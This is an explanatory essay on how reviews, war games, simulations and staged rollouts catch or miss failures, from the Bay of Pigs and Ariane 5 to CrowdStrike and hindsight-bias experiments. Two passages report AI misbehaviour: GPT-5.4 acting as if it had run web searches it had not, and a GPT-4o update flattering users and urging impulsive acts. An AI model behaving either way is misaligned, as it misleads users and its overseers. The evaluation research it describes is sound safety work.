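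The ground force had 826 men, and Castro had an army of 32,000 and a militia of at least 200,000. The exiles had to land and then hold a beachhead long enough to set up a provisional government and inspire uprisings. If the army drove them out, they were to join the guerrillas in the mountains. The chiefs thought the exiles should be able to land and to retreat. They gave holding the beachhead long enough, on which Castro's overthrow depended, "a fair chance of success".

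The details were less encouraging. The exiles had not been trained to land from the sea, and only 18 of the 826 had supply duties. The chiefs warned that the supply arrangements would fail against "moderate, determined resistance". They knew the force only from "second and third hand reports", so they asked for a team of officers to inspect it.

The evaluation gave no number for "fair". David Gray, the general who had briefed the chiefs on the plan, later told the journalist Peter Wyden that it meant about 30%. President Kennedy's advisers took the evaluation as an endorsement, an easy mistake because the chiefs had just described their assessment of the initial landing as "favorable". Later summaries also describe the evaluation differently. The Black Vault's *Chronology of Document Releases Related to the Formulation of U.S. Foreign Policy* (1997) calls it "guarded approval". The State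 Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* says the chiefs saw a fair chance if significant local support developed within two days, but their own sentence does not include that condition.

A plan can be likely to fail even when reviewers comment favourably on nearly every part. The chiefs wrote that the air strikes, the parachute drop and the landing should each succeed, and that the exiles should be able to resist the first counterattacks. If each of those four steps had an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, and a sufficient uprising then had a 70% chance, the chance of all five would be 0.8⁴ × 0.7, or about 29%. That figure would probably have prompted more questions from a reader than the word "fair" did.

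The uprising was the weakest part of the plan because the reasoning about it was circular. The chiefs expected many Cubans to support an invasion, "especially if it showed some early success", but without an uprising or reinforcements, the Cuban army could eventually overrun the beachhead. Air strikes would help the exiles land, but heavy bombing would tend to unite Cubans behind Castro. The chiefs wrote that local volunteers would "undoubtedly" come forward, but nobody could estimate how many.

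### From Trinidad to the Bay of Pigs

Kennedy thought a landing at Trinidad would look too much like an American invasion and asked for something quieter. In March, within days of his request, the CIA proposed other sites. The chiefs judged the Bay of Pigs the best of them but still thought Trinidad more likely to succeed. The new site was surrounded by swamps and about 80 miles from the mountains, which made the retreat almost impossible.

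That retreat had been important to the chiefs' reasoning. They had written in February that a defeat on the beach would not necessarily force the United States to intervene openly, because the exiles could withdraw to the mountains. Even so, when American trainers and the exiles' commanders discussed what to do if the brigade broke up, they agreed to tell nobody below battalion commander about it before the landing. They wanted to avoid defeatist talk, which a premortem is meant to bring out.

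The air plan also changed. The chiefs had assessed strikes on the day before the landing and the day itself, and expected them to succeed if they achieved surprise. The inspection team reported in March that the odds were 85 to 15 against achieving surprise. Eight of the exiles' bombers attacked Cuban airfields on 15 April, two days before the landing, but left some of Castro's aircraft intact. On the evening before the landing, Kennedy cancelled the next strike to hide American involvement, too late for anyone to review how this would affect the plan. Castro's remaining aircraft sank two supply ships, and the invasion collapsed within three days.

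Several of those aircraft were armed jet trainers. The chiefs' evaluation lists no jets among Castro's aircraft, but the chiefs had warned that the strikes could fail if the CIA was wrong about this. In response to the first air raid, Castro's police arrested tens of thousands of suspected opponents, and no general uprising followed.

A reviewer could have listed the conditions the February verdict relied on (surprise, control of the air, a way out and an uprising) and rechecked them after each change to the plan. By the time the exiles landed, most of those conditions no longer held. The original plan to land at Trinidad would probably have failed too, if Gray's estimate of a 30% chance of success was right.

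### Seventy agreements in Oakland

A plan can also fail when nobody is trying to defeat it. In 1966 the Economic Development Administration (EDA), a US federal agency, made $23 million available to Oakland, California, and announced that the money would create 3,000 jobs, mostly for the long-term unemployed. In one project, the Port of Oakland would build an aircraft maintenance hangar and lease it to World Airways, which would hire local people.

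The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky studied the programme in *Implementation* (1973). O'Toole recounts in *The EDA in Oakland* (2011) that funding was available, local officials seemed willing and there was little open conflict, yet after several years almost nothing had happened. Pressman and Wildavsky found the causes to be "of a prosaic and everyday character". World Airways objected to any contract that would let the EDA reclaim money if hiring fell short, and agreed only to supply a hiring plan. The port asked for nearly $5 million more, which the EDA did not refuse until early 1969. Several agencies negotiated over a training programme for almost two years, until one of them vetoed it. By Pressman and Wildavsky's account, the spending had created fewer than 100 jobs by the early 1970s.

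Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 agreements that the programme needed. If each has a 95% chance of being reached and they are independent, the chance of reaching all 70 is 0.95⁷⁰, or about 2.8%. The chance of reaching every agreement falls below one half after 14.

Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that officials have ways to improve these odds. They can ask again after a refusal, combine several agreements into one package, drop parts of the policy, or win over some partners first so that others follow. The table shows the first two tactics applied to Oakland's 70 agreements, assuming that second attempts are independent of the first and that a package of ten is as easy to agree on as a single item.

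| Chance of each agreement | All 70, one attempt each | All 70, up to two attempts each | Seven packages of ten, one attempt each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 in 6 million | 6% | 21% |
| 95% | 2.8% | 84% | 70% |
| 99% | 49% | 99% | 93% |

The results vary so much that the calculation cannot predict whether a programme will succeed. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, concluded that the probabilities had no empirical basis and that the model fitted only one special case. Bowen's tactics also have limits, because an agency that vetoes a training programme for a lasting reason will probably veto it again, and each new attempt takes time. A programme that secures all 70 agreements may still be years too late for the people it was meant to employ.

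Correlation between events also has a different effect here than in the desert. Backup helicopters are less useful when helicopters tend to fail together, but a programme that needs every partner's agreement is more likely to get it when partners tend to agree together. In the extreme case, where one partner's consent always brought the other 69, the chance of full agreement would be 95% instead of 2.8%.

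Not everyone accepts that Oakland was a failure. Miernyk (1977), in *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy*, reports that the city's mayor, John Reading, objected to a favourable review of the book. Reading cited the port's figure that a terminal and an industrial park had produced more than 5,000 jobs, about 40% of them held by minorities. The EDA had spent more than $26 million on 53 projects in the city by the end of 1972, so whether Oakland failed depends partly on which projects and jobs one counts. Miernyk found the dispute hard to settle because the regular employment figures covered five counties rather than Oakland alone.

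Even jobs in Oakland would not necessarily have gone to the people the EDA wanted to help. Many of the young unemployed lacked basic skills, so the hangar was of little use to them without the training programme. A reviewer in 1966 could have listed each agreement the project needed, who could refuse it, and what the EDA would do if they did. For World Airways, this would have shown that the agency had little power to insist on hiring once it had paid for the building. A subsidy for each person hired would have given the company a reason to keep its promise, although it might then have declined to take part.

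### Playing the other side

Unlike the wind loading a tower, an opponent will look for the weakest point in a plan. Partners react too, as World Airways did when it bargained over its contract. Planners also have fewer chances to learn from mistakes than engineers, who can load a test beam until it breaks. The force at Desert One had one night, compared with six field exercises for the Army cadets who tried out the premortem.

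In a war game, people play the opposing sides and respond to each other's moves, while umpires decide the results. A red team takes the opponent's point of view and looks for ways to defeat a plan, with or without a game. Both add something to an ordinary review. Someone reading the Cuban plan might note that Castro could respond to the first air raid, but a person playing Castro has to choose a response and would probably think of arresting likely rebels.

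The player still has to guess what the real opponent would do, and the umpires have to guess too. No game in Washington could have established how many Cubans would join an uprising. If the umpires had taken that number from the CIA, the game would have repeated the plan's most doubtful assumption. The planners could still have used a game to learn how large an uprising the exiles needed, and then asked what evidence they had for one of that size.

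The people who commission a war game can also disregard its result. In the summer of 2002, US Joint Forces Command held Millennium Challenge, a $250 million exercise that combined live forces with computer simulation to test new ways of fighting. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing side, Red. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the American side could not intercept them, then struck first with missiles and small boats. His attack sank 16 American ships in the simulation.

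The controllers restored the fleet and continued the exercise. They also restricted Red's actions, for instance by making it expose its air defences to attack, and Van Riper gave up command partway through. The command later acknowledged in its report that these restrictions had scripted the ending.

The command had a good reason to restore the fleet, because thousands of troops were waiting to take part and it had other things to test. One simulated attack also does not prove that a real one would have sunk 16 ships. The restrictions on Red are harder to defend, because playing against a scripted opponent does not test whether a plan would survive against one who can act freely. The controllers could have recorded the sinking as a result that needed explaining, then started a separate game with the fleet intact and Red still free to choose its moves.

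## Ariane 5 and software releases: prototypes, simulation and staged rollout

The controllers of Millennium Challenge replaced an opponent who could act freely with a scripted one. Engineers testing the flight control of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket made a similar substitution when they simulated many complete flights with software in place of the guidance unit. On the rocket's first flight, on 4 June 1996, the real unit failed about 30 seconds after lift-off. The rocket, Ariane 501, swerved and broke up about 4 km above the launch site in French Guiana.

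The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the failure to software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

### A number too large for 16 bits

The guidance unit measured the rocket's tilt and movement. It sent the results to the main computer, which steered by swivelling the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 had two identical guidance units, one in use and one running as a backup. Their software was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

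The unit calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. The software calculated it as a 64-bit number and then converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value went over the limit. The unit's processor registered an error and shut down, as its specification required.

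The backup unit shut down first, and the active one followed about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to their limit to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke up about two seconds later.

The number came from a function that aligned the unit before launch and served no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4, engineers had kept the function running into the flight so that, if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, they could restart it without repeating an alignment that took at least 45 minutes. They did so once, in 1989. Ariane 5's launch sequence was different and did not need this feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. On Ariane 501, the function would have switched itself off about ten seconds after the failure.

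Like the two pumps in one basement pit, the two units could fail together. They ran the same program and measured the same motion, so an error that stopped one was almost certain to stop the other. The board found that the Ariane programme had planned only for random hardware failures, which a backup can usually cover, so shutting down a unit after any error seemed sensible. It recommended that a unit keep sending its best estimate after an error instead of shutting down.

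### Why the reviews accepted it

Engineers had analysed every operation that could cause such an error, including this conversion, and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, to keep the processor's workload below 80%. They reasoned that the three were either physically limited or far below the maximum.

On Ariane 4, the horizontal bias stayed below the limit. If it had peaked at 8,000, about a quarter of the limit, and increased in proportion to speed, it would have reached 40,000 on Ariane 5.

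A reviewer needed the new rocket's flight path to notice this, but the project's partners had agreed to leave it out of the unit's specification. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked the unprotected variables against trajectory data. The source code did not include the reason they were unprotected, so an outside reviewer would have had to search many other documents for it.

The board acknowledged that reviews on a project of this size deal with thousands of problems and that this one was not easy to spot, but it still called the review process "a contributory factor in the failure". It wanted reviewers to examine the substance of each argument, not just confirm that somebody had made a check. Knight Capital's compliance staff did only the latter with their controls. The board also wanted every critical device to come with a statement of its limits. For the guidance unit, one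 line giving the highest horizontal bias it could handle would have prompted somebody to calculate the value for Ariane 5.

### The unit missing from the simulation

The unit's supplier tested it rigorously for environmental conditions, but not with Ariane 5's countdown and flight path. The supplier could have put it on a turntable and fed it the accelerations predicted for the flight. The board concluded that this would have exposed the fault.

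A second opportunity came at a facility where engineers used many of the rocket's real components to simulate complete flights, including flights with failed equipment or unusual atmospheric conditions. The original plan was to include the guidance units and feed them artificial sensor signals, but the project dropped this in 1992 for four reasons. It considered the units fully tested already. The artificial signals were not precise enough to check the navigation software. Engineers could produce faults on demand only with a model of the unit. The unit also worked in steps of one millisecond and the simulation in steps of six, which made them hard to connect.

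The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board accepted that these arguments were technically valid, but thought the project should have given up some precision to test the real unit with the rest of the system. Engineers could have checked the precision of the guidance separately, by calculation. The test did not need much precision to reveal the overflow, since a signal a few per cent too low would probably have delayed the overflow by only a second or two.

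The weakest of the project's four reasons for leaving the unit out of the full simulation was the first, that it had passed its own tests. Those tests had not included the flight path. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the actual flight path, and it failed in the same way.

### What running something adds to reading

A prototype can reveal physical effects that nobody has modeled. During the Ariane 501 demonstration flight, the hydraulic pressure that moved the main engine's nozzle began to vary about ten times a second, starting 22 seconds after the ignition command. This new effect was unrelated to the loss of the rocket, and the board reported that nobody had fully explained it. A reviewer could hardly have found it in the design documents.

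In a simulation, engineers can repeat a flight hundreds of times, try conditions too dangerous to test in reality, and follow interactions too complicated to trace on paper. But they will see only the interactions included in the model. In the Ariane 5 simulations, the software that stood in for the guidance units evidently did not reproduce the overflow, so running more simulated flights would not have revealed it.

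A simulation can also mislead when it differs from reality in some small way. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method OpenAI researchers used to predict how often a new language model will misbehave once it is released. They took recent conversations between users and an older model and had the new model write the next reply. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the simulation had predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. But it badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. Users' requests had not changed much, and most of the error came from differences between the test environment and the live product.

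In a staged rollout, the software runs on real machines for real users, who may do things that no designer specified. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests before release catch many defects, but that some appear only with the live system's traffic, data and connected services. Meta therefore installs a change on a few machines first and compares them with machines that don't have it. If the first group does worse, most of Meta's systems automatically return to the old version.

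### 30,000 uses

How large does the first stage have to be? If each use fails with probability *p*, and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* uses is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Here (1 − *p*) is the chance that one use goes well, and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that they all do. For a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses, the results are:

| Uses in the first stage | Chance of at least one failure |
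|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

As a rule of thumb, it takes about 3 ÷ *p* uses to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure, where *p* is the chance of failure on each use. So if 30,000 uses go by without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. A rate just under that would still mean nearly 1,000 failures a day for a product with 10 million daily uses.

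Most trials are therefore unlikely to reveal very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only a 9.5% chance of producing it.

One way round this is to look for near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each of a few hundred test questions was to draw a harmful answer, even if the model usually refused. They extrapolated from the riskiest questions to estimate the risk from a much larger set. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method assumes that the test questions resemble the ones people will ask.

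The formula also gives only the chance that a failure happens, not the chance that anyone notices it. Suppose the old version of a program crashes once in 1,000 uses, and a fault in the new version adds one more crash per 10,000 uses. In 30,000 uses, the new version will crash about 33 times instead of 30, but chance alone often changes such a count by five or six. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, engineers would need about 1.6 million uses of each version.

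For this reason, Meta's engineers can skip some checks in the smallest stages. They could set more sensitive limits instead, but these produce false alarms, and KL and colleagues found that engineers stop investigating a check that often raises false alarms. Meta took a year to cut its false alarm rate from 12.1% to 2.7%.

The calculation also assumes that *p* is the same in the first stage as in later ones. If the first users never do what triggers a fault, as during Knight Capital's staged installation, *p* is zero for them, and a longer trial will not reveal the fault.

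### CrowdStrike: the rules that skipped the stages

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. Before July 2024, it released new program code in stages, first to its own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company often sent out new attack-detection rules to keep up with new threats. It treated these rules as data instead of code, and they did not go through the same stages, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

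At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a file of rules that made Windows crash, and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then, according to KL and colleagues, the file had crashed 8.5 million computers. The crashes grounded airlines and disrupted hospitals.

The fault dated from February. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the template for this type of rule had 21 fields, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20 values. In every test, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which accepts any value, so the program never tried to read the missing one. The first four rules CrowdStrike released with this template also had the wildcard, and they worked. A rule in the July file required a specific value in the 21st field, so the program read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

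CrowdStrike had checked the file with another program, which passed it because it, too, expected 21 values. The company also relied on the four earlier successes, but these gave no evidence about the 21st field. Ariane 4's flights similarly gave no evidence about Ariane 5's speed. A reviewer could have found the mismatch by counting the fields and the values, and CrowdStrike has since automated that check.

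Even a tiny first stage would have exposed this fault, because the crash was so common. Even if only half the computers that received the file had crashed, a trial on ten of them would have shown the problem about 999 times out of 1,000. CrowdStrike now releases its rules in stages and lets customers decide when to take them. This leaves some customers unprotected against a new attack for longer, but a trial of a few minutes on ten machines would add little delay.

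### Google Cloud: the code that did not run

On 29 May 2025, Google added a check to Service Control, the program that decides whether to accept each request to its cloud services. Engineers installed the change region by region, according to Google's incident report, which Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) reproduces. But the new code ran only when a certain kind of policy was present, and there was none during the rollout.

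Two weeks later, on 12 June, an automated update added a policy with some fields left blank. Google's databases copied the policy around the world within seconds. The new code could not handle blank fields, so Service Control crashed in every region. Google (2025) reports that the outage lasted three hours and affected dozens of products, including Gmail and Google Meet.

Google had released the code in stages but had not staged the release of the data that triggered it, so two weeks without trouble were no evidence that the new check worked.

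Google wrote in its report that a feature flag would have caught the fault before release. A feature flag lets engineers turn new code on for a few projects at a time, beginning with internal ones. The flag would have helped only if one of those projects had also had a policy that made the new code run. A more direct test would have been to give the program a deliberately incomplete policy before installing it anywhere. Google has also promised to spread this kind of data gradually, which would protect against faults that nobody thought to test for.

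### GPT-4o: the update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Many people enjoyed this behaviour, which made the fault harder to judge than a crash.

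The results of OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who had been given the model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests measured flattery. OpenAI chose to rely on the figures rather than the testers' impressions.

A larger trial would not have helped. The failure was probably common enough to appear within the first few conversations, but nobody was counting it. The trial measured how much people liked the answers, and people tend to like being flattered, so more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in a misleading result. The company had also begun to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its trials relied partly on the same ratings, which made them poorly suited to detecting any flattery the training caused.

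The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. The company thinks the combination weakened the part of the training that had kept flattery in check. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

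Three days after the rollout began, OpenAI decided the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's instructions that night and spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version. It now treats behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when the figures look good.

### When there is no small first step

Some plans allow only one attempt. The rescuers at Desert One could not try the mission with 1% of the force first, and the engineers of Citicorp Center could not try their design on 1% of the tower. They could test parts and models, as the engineers did in the wind tunnel, but they could not test the complete plan or design before carrying it out.

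A first stage is also less useful if people cannot undo it. CrowdStrike withdrew its file after 78 minutes, but that did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Ten days later, the company reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online. People cannot undo some steps at all. If a government releases a foreign insect on one farm to control a pest, it may never be able to remove the insect. Similarly, Williams and colleagues warn that letting an unreleased AI model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict.

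Other failures take time to appear. A program with a memory leak keeps using more memory until it crashes. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) notes that some devices with such a fault crash within minutes and others only after hours. If a fault takes ten hours to crash a machine and a rollout has five stages of two hours each, the last stage begins after eight hours, so every machine has the new version before the first one crashes. Engineers could make each stage last a day, but that would be too slow for an urgent security repair. Even a day's wait would not reveal harm that takes decades to appear, such as disease caused by a building material 20 years after it is installed.

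The last group of failures appears only at full scale. Google's engineers switched off the faulty check everywhere within 40 minutes, and the smaller regions began to recover first. In one of the largest regions, in the central United States, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all needed. Recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

Suppose the database can answer 1,000 requests a second. A region with 500 copies restarts without difficulty. In a region with 5,000 copies, most requests fail, and if those copies all try again a second later, they overload the database again. If each copy waits a random time of up to ten seconds, only about 500 requests arrive each second. Google's program had no such delay. Restarting one small region would not have revealed the problem, but a reviewer who asked what would happen if every copy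 restarted at once could have found it with this calculation.

Pilots of public policies have the same limitation. A scheme that trains 50 welders may find jobs for all of them, but with 5,000 places it would train more than local firms want to hire. Even a well-run pilot cannot reveal this, but counting the vacancies beforehand could.

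## Hindsight: could the missed failures have been foreseen?

Simple checks on paper could have exposed the faults in CrowdStrike's file and Ariane 5's guidance unit, but these checks are easy to name now that the faults have been found. Hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more predictable once it is known, can make a reasonable review look careless. Investigators therefore need ways to tell reasonable reviews from those that were careless.

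### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested for hindsight bias in 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Each of the other four groups first read that one of these outcomes had happened, then estimated the same probabilities.

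| Outcome of the campaign | Estimate without knowing the result | Estimate by the group that read it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several events. The estimate rose in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who read of a British victory rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for those who read of a Gurkha victory.

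A result can be a good reason to revise an estimate. A Gurkha victory, for example, is some evidence that the Gurkhas were strong. In the second experiment, Fischhoff therefore asked students to answer as if they did not know the result. They still rated the outcomes they had read about 9.2 percentage points more likely than students who had not been told the result did. In the third, students guessed how others who did not know the result had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Accident investigators face a similar task when they judge what a review team should have seen.

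Replications of this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists one success and two failures. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports an effect of *d* = 0.60 among 890 people. Here *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) reports no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil, with a pooled *d* of 0.12.

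The wider literature supports a modest effect. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average *d* of 0.39. At that size, a person who knows the outcome will rate it as more likely than a person who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% without bias. The effect was smaller for real events and case histories than for general-knowledge questions. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), an earlier analysis of 122 studies, found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.35, and called the effect small.

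### A flood in Duluth

A modest change in estimates can still reverse many verdicts. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) gave 76 Stanford students an invented case about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to work through the winter and raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. A flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

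Some students acted as members of a planning committee deciding whether to hire the operator. The others acted as jurors after the city had decided not to hire the operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. Both groups heard nearly identical evidence, and the jurors had to judge the probability from what the city knew when it made the decision.

Of the committee members, 24% (6 of 25) would have hired the operator, but 57% of the jurors (29 of 51) held the city liable for not hiring one. The difference may be so large partly because many estimates were close to the threshold. Common answers included 5% and 15%, and moving from one to the other reverses the verdict.

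The percentages do not show which group was right. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that people may underestimate dangers that have not happened yet, which they call a foresight bias. In this case, though, the river's history supports the committee. The river had reached dangerous levels in 5 of the previous 60 years, or about 8%, so the risk would have been below 10% even if something had blocked the bridge in each of those years. A trial also focuses more on blame than a committee hearing does, which may explain some of the difference between the groups.

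### When a sound decision turns out badly

Hindsight bias affects how likely a failure seems to have been, while outcome bias affects how good the decision seems, even when nobody disputes the probabilities. If a bridge collapses after reviewers put the risk at 1 in 10,000, an investigator with hindsight bias will think the risk was obviously higher. An investigator with outcome bias may accept the figure and still call the approval a mistake.

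Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and extend his life expectancy by five years, but that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

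In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated this case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. Participants rated the decision 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The effect also appeared among the 44 people who said that outcomes should not count. Doctors showed a similar effect in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (2024). Emergency physicians and general practitioners assessed four cases, and in three of them, more doctors rated the same care as inadequate when it ended badly.

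An outcome can still be useful evidence about a decision when little else is known. Suppose 10% of review teams are careless, and 1 in 20 designs they approve fails, compared with 1 in 100 for careful teams. After a failure, the chance that the team was careless rises from 10% to about 36%. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, criticises courts for not systematically considering what an outcome can reveal about a decision. But an investigator who has the team's calculations and minutes can judge those directly, so the failure adds much less information.

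### The other 199 warnings

The evidence in the Duluth case included a memo in which the city's disaster commission described how ice or debris could cause a flood and recommended considering a winter operator. Any report on the flood would probably quote it. Yet three-quarters of the committee members, who had the same memo, decided against the operator.

Investigators search the files for warnings about the part that failed, and have little reason to collect warnings about parts that worked. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter, whom Fischhoff quotes, wrote of the attack on Pearl Harbor that afterwards "a signal is always crystal clear". To judge how clear a signal was beforehand, a reader would need to know how many similar warnings were false alarms.

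A large number of false alarms does not by itself excuse engineers for failing to act on a valid concern. Suppose reviewers raise 200 concerns that seem equally serious, and only one is real. Making changes to address all of them, at $50,000 each, would cost $10 million, which is worth paying to prevent a loss of $100 million but not one of $1 million.

Changes can also introduce faults, as when a higher test pressure blew holes in the putty that protected the shuttle's seals. If each change has a 1 in 200 chance of introducing a serious fault, 200 changes have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) of introducing at least one.

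Testing a concern before changing the design is often better. If a $2,000 test detects 90% of real faults and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, 200 tests will cost $400,000 and lead to about 11 changes. Together, the tests and changes will cost just under $1 million. So when a warning has proved right, it is fairer to ask whether anyone checked it than why no one redesigned the part.

### Cases chosen because they failed

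Citicorp Center, the Therac-25, Challenger, Knight Capital and Ariane 5 became case studies because something went wrong. Such cases can show how reviews fail, but not how often. Suppose a group of designs contains 100 serious faults. A book about five of the resulting disasters could look much the same whether reviewers had missed 5 of the faults or 50.

A success rate for reviews would have to include the faults that reviewers caught, but these leave less of a record. The only trace of a caught fault may be a corrected drawing, and Baron and Hershey observe that governments rarely set up inquiries into decisions that turned out well. Even the review that missed Ariane 5's fatal overflow had some success, since engineers protected four other variables against overflow.

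Counting corrections is also an imperfect measure, because some corrected faults would never have caused harm. Engineers still disagree about how serious the flaw in Citicorp Center was, so its repair could count as either a catch or a false alarm. A cleaner method is to plant known faults in a set of designs and count how many the reviewers find. However, people can plant only the kinds of fault they have already thought of, so the results may overstate how well reviewers find unfamiliar ones.

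### Failures that someone foresaw in writing

People can also cite hindsight bias to excuse those who ignored warnings. For example, they could call the Challenger accident unforeseeable, even though engineers had warned in writing about the shuttle's joints.

The Duluth experiment does not help those people much. Its committee members weighed the warning against the contrary evidence, whereas the Rogers Commission found no reply to the engineers' memos. The engineers were entitled to an answer, so criticism of the missing reply would be just as valid if Challenger had landed safely. The same is true of criticism of Knight Capital's financial limit, which could not stop an order. It is much less true of a complaint that somebody should have guessed which server would cause trouble.

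### Judging a review without relying on the outcome

Documents written before the failure are better evidence than memories. In another study Fischhoff describes, people estimated the chances of various events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When they later tried to recall their estimates, they overstated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

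Reviewers can make the record more useful by writing down a probability for each concern when they approve a design. If they give each of 200 concerns a 1 in 200 chance and one comes true, their estimates were reasonable, even though they had rated that concern unlikely.

An investigator can also ask whether a standard method would have listed the failure. The table applies both tests to five failures.

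| Failure | Did anyone write it down beforehand? | Would a standard method have listed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hot gas leaks through the shuttle's joint | Yes, in engineers' memos | Yes; it was on NASA's list of critical items |
| Therac-25 selects the wrong mode | Yes, in the 1983 fault tree, with a tiny probability | Yes |
| Knight's router keeps trading | The SEC mentions no earlier warning | Yes, under the FMEA prompt "fails to stop" |
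| Anti-theft device strands cars after a ferry crossing | Leveson mentions no warning | Not by FMEA; possibly by STPA |
| Hydraulic pressure varies in Ariane 5's engine nozzle | The inquiry board mentions no warning | Perhaps as "degraded output", but without the cause |

Hindsight can bias the last column, because anyone who fills it in already knows what to look for. A 300-row worksheet may also list the failure that later happened without giving anyone a reason to pick it out.

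A stronger test is to give the original documents to independent reviewers who do not know what happened. The organisers should mix in designs that worked, so that reviewers do not assume every design failed, and count the other concerns they raise. If 2 of 20 reviewers find the fault, that suggests each has about a 10% chance of finding it. A panel of three working independently would then find it about 27% of the time, and it would take 22 reviewers to reach 90%, so it would be unfair to call the original panel careless for missing it. If 15 of the 20 find it, a panel of three would find it about 98% of the time, and the original panel's miss would be much harder to excuse.

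Famous disasters are hard to use in this way because reviewers may recognise them, and AI reviewers have probably read about them. Organisers can use obscure cases or change the ending. In *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias in the Process* (2022), Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues gave groups of doctors a case based on a real investigation, with one of three endings: a suicide, a homicide or no incident. An accident investigation agency could do the same with its own staff to find out how much the ending affects their judgment.

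### Can people correct for hindsight?

Warning people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. In one version of the Duluth trial, the judge reminded jurors that hindsight is "always 20/20" and asked them to think of ways events could have turned out differently. Of these jurors, 56% held the city liable, compared with 58% of those who heard no reminder. Guilbault and colleagues also found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. Fischhoff's review *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that warnings have no discernible effect, but that helping people reconstruct their earlier perspective might reduce the bias.

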